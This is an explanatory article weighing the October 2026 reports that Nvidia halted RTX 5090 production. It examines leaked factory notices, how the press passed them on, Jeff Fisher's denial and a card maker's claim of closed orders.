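# Did Nvidia stop making the GeForce RTX 5090? The reports of October 2026 and the evidence for them

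## The card, the chip and what "stopped production" can mean

The GeForce RTX 5090 is the most powerful gaming graphics card sold by Nvidia, the American chip designer. Since October 2026 there have been conflicting accounts of whether Nvidia still makes it. On 10 October Tom's Hardware, citing a leaked factory notice, reported in *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* that the company had stopped selling the card's chip for gaming products. Within a week, the Nvidia executive Jeff Fisher told Taiwanese news sites that the company had not discontinued the card and would keep shipping it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. Around 26 October an unnamed card maker, one of the companies that buy chips from Nvidia and build cards around them, contradicted him. According to TweakPC's *RTX 5090 laut Aussagen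 eines NVIDIA-Partners vor dem Aus* (2026), it said that card makers could order neither the chip nor the memory that goes with it. In mid-November the card was back in stock at Newegg, a large American shop, at three times its launch price or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A card passes through several companies on its way to a shop, and "stopped production" can refer to a decision at more than one of those stages. Such a decision could end the RTX 5090 permanently or only make it scarce.

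### One chip in several cards

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the parallel arithmetic for games and AI, along with memory, power circuitry and a cooler. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. In November 2026, TechPowerUp's *Newegg's RTX 5090 Restock Starts at $6,599, More Than Triple the MSRP* still compared shop prices with that figure. Nvidia's architecture paper for the GeForce cards lists 32GB of GDDR7 graphics memory on a 512-bit bus, which means that 512 data lines connect the GPU to its memory. Each line carries 28 gigabits a second, so the card can move 1,792 gigabytes a second (512 × 28 ÷ 8).

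The GPU itself is a single piece of silicon, called a die, code-named GB202. It measures 750 square millimeters and holds 92.2 billion transistors. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it on a process called 4N, a version of its 4-nanometer technology customized for Nvidia. The die is so large that, by the usual approximation, only about 70 fit whole on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, including any faulty ones.

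A complete GB202 has 24,576 cores, in 192 blocks of 128 that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). On a die this large, some blocks often come out defective, and by switching a few off Nvidia can sell dies it would otherwise scrap. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of the 192 blocks. Dies with more working blocks can go into the RTX Pro 6000, a card for professional workstations. Chips and Cheese compared the two cards in *Blackwell* and found the same 750-square-millimeter die in both. The figures below come from the GeForce paper and Nvidia's matching paper for its professional cards.

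| | Complete GB202 | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 6000 Workstation | RTX Pro 6000 Max-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active SMs | 192 | 170 | 188 | 188 |
| Cores | 24,576 | 21,760 | 24,064 | 24,064 |
| L2 cache (fast memory on the die) | 128MB | 96MB | 128MB | 128MB |
| Graphics memory | – | 32GB | 96GB | 96GB |
| Power | – | 575W | 600W | 300W |

The text of Nvidia's paper on its professional cards describes the RTX Pro 6000 cards as using the full GB202, but the specifications list 188 SMs, slightly fewer than the full chip has. Chips and Cheese also gives 188. One RTX Pro 6000 uses as much GDDR7 as three RTX 5090s.

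At least two more kinds of product use the die. Nvidia lists a smaller professional card, the RTX Pro 5000, with 48GB, and sells "D" variants of the RTX 5090 only in China. Tony Yu, who heads Asus in China, took one of these variants apart, and TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU* showed the GB202 inside. The next gaming card down, the RTX 5080, uses a much smaller die, GB203, so Nvidia can keep making that card even if it stops making GB202.

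GB202 is a different chip from those in Nvidia's big AI systems, though they all carry the Blackwell name. Nvidia describes its data-center Blackwell GPUs as two joined dies with 208 billion transistors in total, made on TSMC's 4NP process, which HWCooling, in *Blackwell*, explains as a further tuning of 4N. Nvidia can't turn a finished GB202 into one of those GPUs, so a report that it is moving the RTX 5090's silicon to AI can mean either of two things. Nvidia may be putting GB202 dies into RTX Pro cards, which sell for more and which it makes for servers as well as workstations. Tom's Hardware described roughly this on 10 October, and it would leave GB202 in production. Or Nvidia may be cutting GB202 production by ordering fewer wafers, to free factory capacity for its AI accelerators, which Tom's Hardware a week later thought was the likely motive behind the rumored halt.

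### From wafer to shop

TSMC makes the RTX 5090's chip, the GB202, on wafers that Nvidia orders. After the wafers are cut and the dies tested, Nvidia decides which card each good die will go into, a decision the trade calls allocation. Because allocation comes late in manufacturing, Nvidia can change the split between gaming and professional cards without changing anything at TSMC.

For a gaming card, Nvidia sells the GPU to a card maker such as Asus or MSI, generally in a kit with the memory. Early in 2026 there were rumors that Nvidia would stop supplying the memory. HWCooling, in *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%*, cited a leaker known as MEGAsizeGPU as saying that the bundling continued. It explained that the bundling matters because card makers are comparatively small and could not buy memory chips on their own at a reasonable price. If Nvidia has GB202 dies but is short of GDDR7,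 the card maker gets no kit, which looks much the same to the card maker as a shortage of dies.

The card maker adds its own circuit board and cooler, assembles and tests the card, and sells it to a distributor, which sells it to retailers. Nvidia skips some of these steps for the Founders Edition, which it sells under its own name, but HWCooling notes that other companies' models make up most of the market.

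Every company along this route holds some stock, so a halt would take time to show. A card maker learns that orders are closed when it tries to place one. Its own suppliers notice next, and there is some sign that they did. In late October, Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090*, for the German site Hardwareluxx, that suppliers were expecting fewer orders. Shops notice last, after the card makers have used up their kits and the distributors have emptied their warehouses. None of these companies publishes how many RTX 5090s or kits it holds, so the delay is hard to estimate in weeks.

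Shop stock is therefore a slow and rather noisy signal of production. The cards that Newegg had in mid-November, five weeks after the first report, could have come from kits that left Nvidia before October. Shops can also run out while production continues unchanged, because a rumor of a halt can make buyers hurry and sellers hold back stock.

### Four events that a headline can call a halt

At least four different situations could lie behind a headline about the end of the RTX 5090:

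- (a) TSMC no longer makes GB202.
- (b) TSMC makes GB202, but Nvidia allocates none of it to GeForce cards.
- (c) Nvidia has closed new orders for the RTX 5090 but still ships earlier ones.
- (d) Production of the RTX 5090 continues at a low rate.

Case (a) is the most drastic, because it would also end the RTX Pro cards that use this die. Its effects would take time to appear, because wafers already in the factory would keep coming out for a while. The October leaks do not fit this case. One of the two leakers Tom's Hardware cited expected GB202 to go only into professional and data-center cards from then on, which would require the chip to stay in production.

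The leakers described case (b). The Tom's Hardware headline reported that Nvidia was halting production of the RTX 5090, while the article reported that Nvidia was stopping sales of GB202 for that card and its D variants. The distinction makes no difference to a gamer, but it matters when testing a denial. Olšan, in *Je GeForce RTX 5090 mrtvá, nebo ne?* on the Czech site Cnews, pointed out that it was unclear whether Fisher had been talking only about production of the chip, which Nvidia also uses in AI products. A statement that GB202 remains in production would be true in case (b) even if no new RTX 5090 were ever made. Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, took Fisher to mean that the card was still being manufactured and shipped to partners. On that reading, the denial contradicts case (b).

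The unnamed card maker's account points to case (c). According to TweakPC, card makers could still place orders and wait during earlier shortages, but now they could not order at all. But PlayGround.ru, in *Партнёры NVIDIA больше не могут заказать чипы GB202 с 32 ГБ памяти*, added that the same company had received no formal notice of discontinuation, which the trade calls an end-of-life (EOL) notice. All four situations can arise without such a notice, so a statement that the card is not EOL does not rule any of them out.

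Case (d) has a recent precedent. When reports in early 2026 said the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti was disappearing, Nvidia answered that it had discontinued nothing and was still supplying every model, but it did not say in what quantity. HWCooling concluded that Nvidia was restricting supply of the card and had not formally discontinued it.

The four cases would leave different traces:

| Case | RTX Pro cards on GB202 | A card maker's new RTX 5090 order | RTX 5090 in shops |
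|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No more GB202 | Run out eventually | Nvidia refuses it | Runs out |
| (b) None for GeForce | Continue, perhaps in larger numbers | Nvidia refuses it | Runs out |
| (c) New orders closed | Continue | Nvidia refuses it | Arrives until the earlier orders are filled |
| (d) Low rate | Continue | Nvidia accepts it, for a small quantity or a late date | Scarce, with occasional restocks |

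So a refused order is good evidence against (d) in its plain form, but it doesn't show which of the other three is true. Shops would look much the same in all four cases for the first few weeks.

An invented example shows how both sides can be telling the truth in case (c). Suppose a card maker orders 3,000 RTX 5090 kits in August, and Nvidia agrees to deliver 1,000 a month in September, October and November. On 1 October Nvidia stops taking new orders. In mid-October a journalist asks Nvidia whether it has discontinued the card. Nvidia accurately answers that it has not and that it is shipping to partners, since 1,000 kits are going out that month and nobody has issued an EOL notice. The card maker, also accurately, tells the journalist that it cannot order the card. In late November a shop receives a few hundred cards built from the October kits, and buyers reasonably take this as proof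 that the rumor was false.

The example leaves open whether Nvidia will take orders again. If it does so in January, the episode was a pause, and the card continues at a low rate, as in (d). If it never does, the November kits were the last, and the RTX 5090 effectively ended on 1 October, while Nvidia could still truthfully say that it was shipping.

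## The leaked factory notice and the press reports built on it

The reports that Nvidia had stopped supplying the RTX 5090 go back to two posts on X, both from 10 October 2026. A leaker with the account @hongxing2020 posted at 04:44 UTC (the evening of 9 October at Nvidia's headquarters in California), and the leaker MEGAsizeGPU followed at 07:08 UTC. The times come from the posts' ID numbers, which encode when each was posted.

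### What the two posts claimed

Tom's Hardware printed an English translation of the text that @hongxing2020 had passed on. It makes three claims:

- Nvidia "will no longer manufacture any RTX 5090 models", including the D variants for China.
- The top GeForce card will be an RTX 5080 with 24GB of memory, a model that Nvidia had not announced.
- Nvidia will discontinue the existing RTX 5080, which has 16GB.

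The text ends with a request to spread the word. It opens by attributing its contents to "a notification from the factory", so it appears to be a message about a notice, not the notice itself. Someone who had read or heard about the notice wrote the message, which then reached the press through @hongxing2020. Tom's Hardware described the factory as unknown. It could be a card maker's assembly plant, a contractor's, or conceivably TSMC's. An assembly plant seems most likely, because two of the three claims concern which versions of a finished card will exist, and TSMC has little need to know that.

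The word "manufacture" is also imprecise, because card makers, rather than Nvidia, build most RTX 5090s. Tom's Hardware took it to mean that Nvidia had stopped selling the chip to those companies. That is the most sensible reading, but it is an interpretation.

MEGAsizeGPU's post was much shorter. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, quoted its central line: "All future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive". This line specifies where the chips are going, which the factory message does not include. It does not specify when "future" begins or what happens to kits that Nvidia had already agreed to deliver. The line would be true if Nvidia had stopped supplying GB202 dies for GeForce altogether, and arguably also if it had stopped taking new orders but was still filling old ones.

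### One leaker with two names

Tom's Hardware named the second leaker as @Zed__Wang, and Lilly named him as MEGAsizeGPU. These are the handle and display name of the same X account. Judd (2026), in *RTX 5090 GPUs discontinued by Nvidia*, and Silva, in *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, both credited MEGAsizeGPU and linked to the same post by @Zed__Wang.

The double name had already caused some confusion in January 2026, when a rumor spread that Nvidia had cut its supply of GPUs to card makers by 15 to 20%. Khan (2026), in *NVIDIA Has Rumoredly Cut Down GPU Supply To AICs By 15-20%*, credited @Zed__Wang, while Notebookcheck credited MEGAsizeGPU. Khan's site, Wccftech, gives each rumor a probability and rated this one at 90%. That is in its top band, which starts at 81% and is reserved for rumors with "multiple reliable sources", so the rating depends partly on how many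 separate sources a rumor has.

An invented example shows roughly how much. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a leaker of this kind is three times as likely to post such a claim when it is true as when it is false. One leaker moves the reader to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Two leakers with separate information move the reader to 9 to 1, or 90%. A reader who mistakes @Zed__Wang and MEGAsizeGPU for two people, and adds @hongxing2020, reaches 27 to 1, or 96%, which the evidence doesn't support.

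Even the 90% figure depends on @hongxing2020 and MEGAsizeGPU having learned of the halt separately, which is hard to establish. MEGAsizeGPU posted two hours and 24 minutes after @hongxing2020, so he had time to read the earlier post. His post has different content, which counts against simple copying. But anyone who knew that Nvidia uses GB202 only in GeForce and RTX Pro cards could have worked out that the chips would go to RTX Pro if GeForce no longer got them.

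HWCooling, writing about the January rumors, assumed that MEGAsizeGPU got his information from certain card makers and could not speak for the others. If the message that @hongxing2020 published also came from a card maker's factory, both leakers might be relaying a single communication from Nvidia. Their agreement would then make it less likely that someone had invented the message, but not more likely that the communication applied to every card maker or that Nvidia would stick to it.

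### How the press passed it on

The first articles appeared within hours. *NVIDIA abandonnerait la RTX 5090* (Nerces, 2026) was published on the French site Clubic at 10:13 UTC, about three hours after MEGAsizeGPU's post. Lilly's article for the American site HotHardware followed at 13:11 UTC, and Tom's Hardware published on the same day. Both relied on the same two leakers, whom Lilly called prominent. Lilly also checked the retailer Best Buy himself and found nearly every RTX 5090 model sold out, but this was evidence about retail stock, not production.

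Later articles relied less directly on the posts. Spider's Web's *RTX 5090 może zniknąć z półek. Nvidia ma szykować dużą zmianę* (2026), published in Poland on 11 October, attributed the news only to "leaks". Silva, at the British site KitGuru, took MEGAsizeGPU's claim from Wccftech around 12 October. Judd, at Digital Foundry, listed the hardware news site VideoCardz as a source. Miranda's *NVIDIA mata la RTX 5090 para ganar más dinero con la IA* (2026), written for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, drew on Tom's Hardware and on Judd, so part of it had already passed through two other newsrooms. In Taiwan, *輝達傳停產 RTX 5090 旗艦遊戲卡 全力轉攻 AI 晶片市場* (吳, 2026) cited "foreign media". PlayGround.ru's *NVIDIA прекращает выпуск RTX 5090* credited only MEGAsizeGPU. Olšan's *Konec GeForce RTX 5090* named both leakers and cited VideoCardz and a site called Benchlife.

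| Date | Report | Leakers credited | Other outlets cited | What the headline has Nvidia doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Oct | Tom's Hardware | Both | None | "Reportedly" halting production |
| 10 Oct | Lilly | Both | None | Perhaps scrapping production |
| 10 Oct | PlayGround.ru | MEGAsizeGPU | None | Ending production |
| 12 Oct | Judd | Both, for different claims | VideoCardz | Discontinuing the card, according to a "report" |
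| About 12 Oct | Silva | Both, for different claims | Wccftech | Replacing the RTX 5080, according to rumor |
| 12 Oct | Miranda | Both, one of them unnamed | Tom's Hardware, Digital Foundry | Killing the card |
| 13 Oct | 吳 | Both | "Foreign media" | Ending production, according to rumor |
| 13 Oct | Olšan | Both | VideoCardz, Benchlife | Having canceled production |

None of these eight articles cites its own source for the halt, so together they provide about as much evidence as the two posts.

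Unlike the other outlets earlier in the chain of reports, Benchlife, a Taiwanese hardware site, may have had its own sources. Olšan linked to a Benchlife article about Nvidia ending the allocation of GB202 to card makers, and he cited the site for the claim that the 16GB RTX 5080 might be dropped too. Benchlife attributed an earlier story about GeForce cuts to board makers in China and people in the GPU supply chain, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia could drastically reduce supply of its RTX 5000 gaming GPUs*. If the October news also came from such contacts, Benchlife is a third independent source and a valuable one. But the end of the 16GB RTX 5080 is also one of the three claims in the message that @hongxing2020 published, and Olšan did not explain how Benchlife knew of it, so the evidence is too weak to count Benchlife as independent.

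VideoCardz is a similar case. Olšan cited two of its articles, one on the halt and one on the 24GB RTX 5080. According to the title of the second, card makers were still waiting for details, which suggests that VideoCardz had some contact with them about the new model. It is weaker evidence of contact about the RTX 5090.

### Who confirmed whom

Tom's Hardware wrote that @Zed__Wang (MEGAsizeGPU) had "confirmed" the factory message. Three days later, Olšan wrote that MEGAsizeGPU broke the news and @hongxing2020 confirmed it. The times of the posts show that Tom's Hardware had the order right. 吳 wrote that both leakers confirmed the news, which leaves it without an original source.

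The verb "confirm" matters more than the order. Reporters ordinarily confirm a story by getting it from someone with separate knowledge. On 10 October, a second leaker only posted a compatible claim a little over two hours later. PC Format's *To koniec kart RTX 5090?* (2026) said more carefully that MEGAsizeGPU seemed to confirm the rumors.

Later reports also made other details more definite. Miranda's article turned the "unknown factory" of Tom's Hardware into a Chinese factory, and the two leakers into "multiple" leakers with good records. Miranda also credited @hongxing2020 with saying that the 24GB RTX 5080 was ready to go on sale, but the message that Tom's Hardware translated says only that this card will be the top model. Miranda's link for the statement led instead to a post by MEGAsizeGPU, who made a different claim. Olšan wrote that, according to @hongxing2020, Nvidia had already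 informed the card makers. That is plausible and may be a fair reading of "notification", but the translated text is less specific about the recipients.

### Professional cards, data centers and the RTX 5080

The reports differ on where the GB202 chips were to go. MEGAsizeGPU's line mentions only RTX Pro. Tom's Hardware paraphrased it as data center and professional graphics cards. Silva listed the RTX Pro 6000, 5500 and 5000 and described all three as workstation cards. 吳 named RTX Pro and data-center hardware as if they were separate destinations. Miranda opened by saying that Nvidia was reserving the chips for AI and data centers.

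The difference is probably mostly in wording. Nvidia also makes RTX Pro cards for servers, and PC Format described the whole series as one for servers and data centers, so a GB202 chip can go to a data center and still be "RTX Pro exclusive". But when RTX Pro isn't mentioned, a reader of Miranda's first paragraph could easily conclude that Nvidia was going to put the RTX 5090's chip into its big AI systems, which use a different chip. Olšan avoided this in his text by explaining that TSMC would keep making GB202 and Nvidia would only stop allocating it to gaming cards, but his headline has the chips going to "AI".

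The reports also disagree about which card the 24GB RTX 5080 replaces. In Silva's headline it replaces the 16GB RTX 5080, while in GRYOnline.pl's *RTX 5090 znika z rynku* an improved RTX 5080 replaces the RTX 5090. Both follow from the factory message, in which the 24GB card replaces the RTX 5090 at the top of the range and also replaces the 16GB card.

Judd attributed the claim about the end of the RTX 5090 to MEGAsizeGPU and treated the 24GB card as a separate rumor from @hongxing2020. He expected the existing 16GB RTX 5080 to become the top GeForce card if the RTX 5090 disappeared. Silva divided the claims between the leakers in the same way. This division omits that @hongxing2020 had published the claims about both cards together, and earlier than MEGAsizeGPU. It also obscures how much weaker the sourcing is for the end of the 16GB RTX 5080, which rests on @hongxing2020, with Benchlife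 as a possible second source, whereas two leakers reported the end of the RTX 5090.

### How the hedges wore off

Tom's Hardware called the claim unverified and said it was not an official Nvidia announcement. Lilly wrote "if true" and referred to "unofficial chatter". Nerces put a question mark in his headline and used the conditional *abandonnerait*, which French journalists use to mark a claim as someone else's. Miranda used the Spanish conditional the same way in his subheading, writing that Nvidia *habría dejado de fabricar* the card (roughly, "has reportedly stopped making" it), but in his headline he wrote without qualification that Nvidia "kills" the RTX 5090.

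Olšan's article of 13 October shows the same split. Its headline says Nvidia has canceled production, and the introduction already calls the card history, but the body repeatedly uses *prý* and *údajně*, Czech for "supposedly" and "allegedly". In Poland, Telepolis.pl's *NVIDIA rezygnuje z karty graficznej. Da nam za to protezę* announced that Nvidia was giving up the card and would offer gamers a "prosthesis" in its place. GRYOnline.pl's headline states as fact that the RTX 5090 is disappearing from the market and credits "insiders" only with the news about its successor, although the summary underneath says that Nvidia "allegedly" ended production.

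So later reports were not consistently less cautious than earlier ones. PlayGround.ru's headline on the first day stated the claim as fact, with "allegedly" applied only to the chips' move to RTX Pro, while 吳's headline on 13 October still included the character 傳, "rumored". More often, reports kept the hedge in the text but dropped it from the headline, which is the part that news aggregators and search results show.

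The strongest wording came on 16 October, when Olšan, in *RIP GeForce RTX 5090*, called the cancellation official because Nvidia had removed the card from its website and shops were removing it too. This was at least a new kind of evidence, since Nvidia itself had removed the listing, but a company can also take down a product page because the product is temporarily out of stock. On the same day, 羽神翼 (2026), in *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*, reported Jeff Fisher's denial from Taipei. Lilly, whose outlet had been among the first to report the rumor, covered the denial three days later.

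### What someone at a factory can know

If the notice is genuine, it is good evidence of what one factory is doing. People at an assembly plant know whether kits are arriving and whether the RTX 5090 is on next month's schedule. A halt in production affects shops last, so a leak from the plant can be right even while the card is still on sale.

Factory staff see much less of what happens elsewhere. Those at a plant that builds for one card maker don't know what Nvidia has promised another, and HWCooling's remark about MEGAsizeGPU's contacts points to the same limit. Staff also can't see how many GB202 wafers TSMC is running. They can only repeat what they have been told about the future, and Nvidia can still change the allocation. A notice that was accurate in early October could be out of date by December.

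Anyone holding a stock of RTX 5090s could benefit from a message that the card is finished, with a request to pass it on. Nothing in these reports suggests that a dealer planted the message, but they do not identify the factory or the writer, so outsiders cannot rule it out. Rumors of the card's end had also circulated before. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 GPU Production Remains Normal*, written when the card cost "over two grand", dismissed one round of them and mentioned another from a few months earlier.

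Buyers will be able to check the factory message's claims about the RTX 5080. According to 吳, the 24GB model is rumored for the first quarter of 2027. If Nvidia launches it then and withdraws the 16GB card, whoever wrote the message probably had access to Nvidia's plans, and its claim about the RTX 5090 becomes more believable. If the 16GB card is still in production next summer, the message was wrong about one of its three claims, and there would be less reason to trust it on the RTX 5090.

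## Nvidia's denials and the card makers' account of closed orders

The press reported Jeff Fisher's denial of 16 October 2026 mainly in Chinese. The unnamed card maker's account appeared about ten days later, and German, Russian and Ukrainian sites summarized it. Some of the apparent conflict between the two may therefore come from translation.

### What Fisher told reporters in Taipei

Fisher is the senior vice president for Nvidia's personal computing business, which includes GeForce. He took questions from reporters in Taipei at a launch party for the first computers built on RTX Spark, a new Nvidia chip for PCs. 羽神翼, writing for the Taiwanese gaming site 4Gamers, published Fisher's answer at 9 p.m. local time. The Central News Agency, Taiwan's national news agency, also had a reporter at the party, and the agency's story appeared an hour and a half later in Newtalk's *傳旗艦顯卡RTX 5090停產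 輝達高層駁斥：將持續供貨* (2026).

The American press was somewhat suspicious of the remark. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese outlets 4Gamers and SJTV, called the interview "purported" and put a joke about a bridge salesman under its headline. It said that it and many other sites had asked Nvidia for an official comment and received none.

According to 4Gamers, Fisher first acknowledged that the supply chain was a little tight and said that Nvidia was doing its utmost to get products to market. The sentence about the RTX 5090 came next. In close translation, its parts are:

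- "although the RTX 5090 ('s chip) has other variants" (雖然 RTX 5090（的晶片）有其他變體)
- "it has indeed not gone out of production" (但確實沒有停產)
- "Nvidia will continue shipping" (NVIDIA 將持續出貨)
- "this is very important" (這非常重要)

The brackets around "'s chip" are in the Chinese text, inside the quotation marks. The previous sentence has "capacity" in brackets after "supply chain", so both look like the reporter's clarifications rather than Fisher's words. The second part has no subject, which is normal in Chinese, and a reader has to supply one from the first part, which could be the RTX 5090 or its chip. The verb 停產 can also mean either that a factory has stopped making something or that a company has discontinued it.

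The news agency's account gives more detail about the question and about what Fisher said of the card. Reporters asked him about talk that the RTX 5090 was about to reach "End of Life" (the agency gives the English term) and go out of production. He answered that this was not true and that Nvidia would continue to ship the RTX 5090. He said the card was still a "super important part" of Nvidia's product line, a phrase the agency kept in English. 4Gamers probably condensed this into "this is very important", which seems to describe the shipping. If so, the 4Gamers sentence is a compressed translation, and it is risky to rely on its exact grammar. The agency's story does not include the remark about variants.

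Fisher spent much of the rest of his answer defending Nvidia's commitment to gamers. He said Nvidia would not be what it is today without GeForce. He also said that GeForce led to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general computing work on graphics chips, and that CUDA made the AI market possible.

### The card or the chip?

Lilly thought the answer settled the matter. He used an English translation of the 4Gamers quotation by Uniko's Hardware, an account on X, that includes the phrase "other variants of the RTX 5090 GPU". In his own summary, he wrote that manufacturing and shipments to partners were continuing and that Nvidia had no plans to stop shipping the card. 沒有停產 can reasonably be read to mean that manufacturing was continuing. But neither 4Gamers nor the news agency mentions partners, and neither reports Fisher saying anything about Nvidia's plans beyond a general promise to keep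 shipping.

Olšan ran the same quotation through two machine translators. Firefox's version referred to other variants of the RTX 5090, while Google's referred to other variants of the RTX 5090 chip. He suggested that Fisher might have shifted the conversation to the other products that use GB202, and he thought it fairly likely that the denial meant only that Nvidia was still making the chip. If so, Fisher's statement would have matched the leak, which said that Nvidia was ending production of the gaming card but still making GB202.

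Olšan's case rested largely on evidence other than Fisher's wording. Large shops had sold out, prices had risen sharply, and the hardware site VideoCardz had written that the news about GB202 came from several sources. He also thought Fisher might have been vague on purpose, because ending the card would anger gamers. He acknowledged that having Fisher's words only indirectly, through Chinese, weakened his position.

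The wording better supports Lilly's reading, at least of what Fisher was talking about. The reporters had asked about the RTX 5090, and according to the news agency, he promised to ship it and described it as part of the product line. 羽神翼 also named the GeForce card, not its chip, in both the headline and the opening sentence.

The word "although" also suggests Fisher meant that the RTX 5090 is still in production even though its chip goes into other products too. On Olšan's reading, Fisher said that the chip is still in production although it has other variants. But those variants would be the reason for keeping the chip in production, so "because" would make more sense.

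The best argument for Olšan's view is grammatical. If the bracketed words are part of the sentence, its nearest subject is "the RTX 5090's chip", and the sentence means that the chip has not gone out of production. But this argument is weak because Fisher probably did not say the bracketed words. A recording of his answer in the original language would settle the point. Even without one, he very likely meant the card.

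### What the denial did not cover

Fisher was referring to the card, but that is not enough to support Lilly's claim that he had settled the matter. Both Taiwanese accounts discuss whether the RTX 5090 was going out of production. Neither includes a statement from Fisher on whether Nvidia was still accepting orders for it, or how many GB202 dies it would allocate to GeForce in the coming months.

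Some coverage made the denial look broader. *英伟达否认RTX 5090停产传闻，承认供应链产能受限* (2026), which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 republished from the technology site IT Home, says Fisher called the "related" reports untrue. It then summarizes MEGAsizeGPU's claim that Nvidia was moving GB202 from gaming cards to RTX Pro, so a reader could easily conclude that Fisher had rejected that claim. In the news agency's account, he rejected the report that the card was going out of production, and there was no mention of how Nvidia was allocating the chip.

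The promise to "continue shipping" has no quantity or end date, so it would be true even if only the last deliveries under old orders remained. Fisher called the card a "super important part" of the range, which suggests he expected more than a few last deliveries. But an executive at a launch party could say this about a product whose next production run was uncertain.

Nvidia has been more precise on other occasions. In September 2025, Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA RTX 50 Founders Edition GPUs Have Not Been Discontinued* (2025) quoted a GeForce spokesperson as saying that Founders Edition cards "continue to be in production". The company gave Wccftech this statement in English, so its wording did not depend on a translation. But it covered only production, and a similar statement about the RTX 5090 in October 2026 would not have shown whether card makers could place new orders.

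On 27 October TweakPC wrote that Nvidia had recently said it had not discontinued the RTX 5090 and would keep shipping it, and that the company blamed a continuing shortage of memory and components. TweakPC paraphrased this and did not say when Nvidia made the statement or to whom, so it could be a separate statement or a looser account of Fisher's answer. Either way, the mention of memory is new, because both Taiwanese accounts refer only to a general supply constraint.

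A memory shortage would explain why the card is scarce without contradicting the leak, because Nvidia still has to decide which products get the memory it has. If Nvidia supplies professional cards first, it can truthfully blame a shortage for the missing gaming cards, and MEGAsizeGPU can still be right about where the chips are going. TweakPC's paraphrase, like Fisher's statement, does not address new orders or the share of GB202 chips that GeForce will get.

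### The card maker's refused orders

The card maker's main claim is that card makers can order neither GB202 nor the 32GB of GDDR7 that goes with it. Since the two generally come as a kit, this doesn't show which of them is missing.

It is unclear who spoke to the card maker. TweakPC took the story from TweakTown, but its link to the TweakTown article contains the word "reportedly", which suggests that TweakTown was passing on someone else's report. The Ukrainian site Internetua, in *Компанія NVIDIA припинила приймати замовлення на RTX 5090, попри офіційні заперечення* (2026), credited VideoCardz. The summaries all describe a single anonymous partner of Nvidia, so they probably come from one company, and perhaps from one conversation.

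The summaries disagree on an important detail, which is what kinds of orders were affected. TweakPC wrote that card makers could not even place advance orders (*Vorbestellungen*). PlayGround.ru wrote in the headline of its first article on the subject that even deferred deliveries were unavailable. Internetua wrote that the restriction allegedly extended to earlier orders still in the queue. All three could be attempts to translate the English "back order", an order that a supplier accepts now and fills once it has stock.

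If the card maker meant that it could not place back orders, Nvidia had stopped taking new orders but might still have been filling older ones. If Internetua is right, Nvidia had also stopped filling the older orders, and Fisher's promise to keep shipping would be false for at least this customer. The first interpretation is more likely, because TweakPC's comparison with earlier shortages, when card makers could still order and wait, makes sense only if the card maker was talking about new orders.

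Refusing back orders is stronger evidence than slow delivery that production has ended. In an ordinary shortage, a supplier has good reason to accept back orders, because they help it keep customers and plan production. A supplier that refuses them may have decided to stop making the product. But Nvidia may just not want to commit to deliveries, perhaps at an agreed price, while it doesn't know when it will get memory or what the memory will cost. In that case, it could close orders in October and reopen them in the new year.

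PlayGround.ru reported that Nvidia had issued no end-of-life (EOL) notice, which fits this milder explanation slightly better. In the electronics trade, such a notice usually sets a deadline for final orders so that customers can stock up. Here orders closed without that opportunity, which looks more like a supply problem than a planned retirement. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia could also retire the card quietly to avoid the headlines that a formal notice would bring.

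Internetua also reports that the card maker itself blamed a shortage of parts rather than an official end of production, which would be close to Nvidia's own explanation. But Internetua may only be loosely paraphrasing the same point about the missing notice, since neither TweakPC nor PlayGround.ru attributes this explanation to the card maker.

A card maker knows first-hand whether Nvidia accepts its orders, so its account is better evidence on this point than the leaks of 10 October. It does not know what Nvidia has agreed with other card makers. TweakPC writes "manufacturers", and the headline of Schilling's article also uses the plural for card makers, but a single company's account cannot establish that Nvidia is refusing everyone. Nvidia might be keeping the few available kits for its largest customers or its own Founders Edition, and turning smaller companies away.

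The company, like anyone with unsold RTX 5090s, could gain from such news. But it depends on Nvidia for its main component and takes a risk by contradicting an Nvidia executive, even anonymously.

Schilling's report that suppliers were expecting fewer orders gives some support to the card makers' account. A company that makes coolers, for example, needs to know in advance how many to build, so its order book is a useful check on what card makers tell the press. The check is not fully independent, because a supplier's expectations come largely from the card makers themselves. Suppliers would also expect fewer orders if Nvidia had only reduced production of the RTX 5090.

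A laptop maker gave similar but weaker evidence in TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day*, describing "massive price increases and extremely limited supply". The company did not suggest that Nvidia had closed orders. The laptop RTX 5090 also uses the smaller GB203 die, so if the company meant that version, its experience reveals little about GB202.

### Which statements can be true together

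The table tests each statement against the four situations that a headline can call a halt.

| Statement | (a) No more GB202 | (b) None for GeForce | (c) New orders closed | (d) Low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher: Nvidia has not discontinued the card | True only in the formal sense | True only in the formal sense | True, if orders may reopen | True |
| Fisher: Nvidia will continue shipping it | Until the chips run out | Until kits already set aside run out | Until earlier orders are filled | True |
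| Card maker: no new orders, even for later delivery | True | True | True | True only if Nvidia still supplies others |
| Card maker: no EOL notice | Possible | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Schilling's suppliers: fewer orders | True | True | True | True |
| Internetua's version: earlier orders blocked too | Possible | True | False | True only if Nvidia still supplies others |
| MEGAsizeGPU: all future GB202 goes to RTX Pro | False | True | True, if "future" excludes kits already promised | False |

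Case (c) best fits what Fisher and the card maker said, since Nvidia could be filling old orders while refusing new ones. It also fits MEGAsizeGPU's claim if he meant chips that Nvidia had not yet promised to anyone. Only Internetua's version of the refusal would have to be wrong, and that is probably a translation error.

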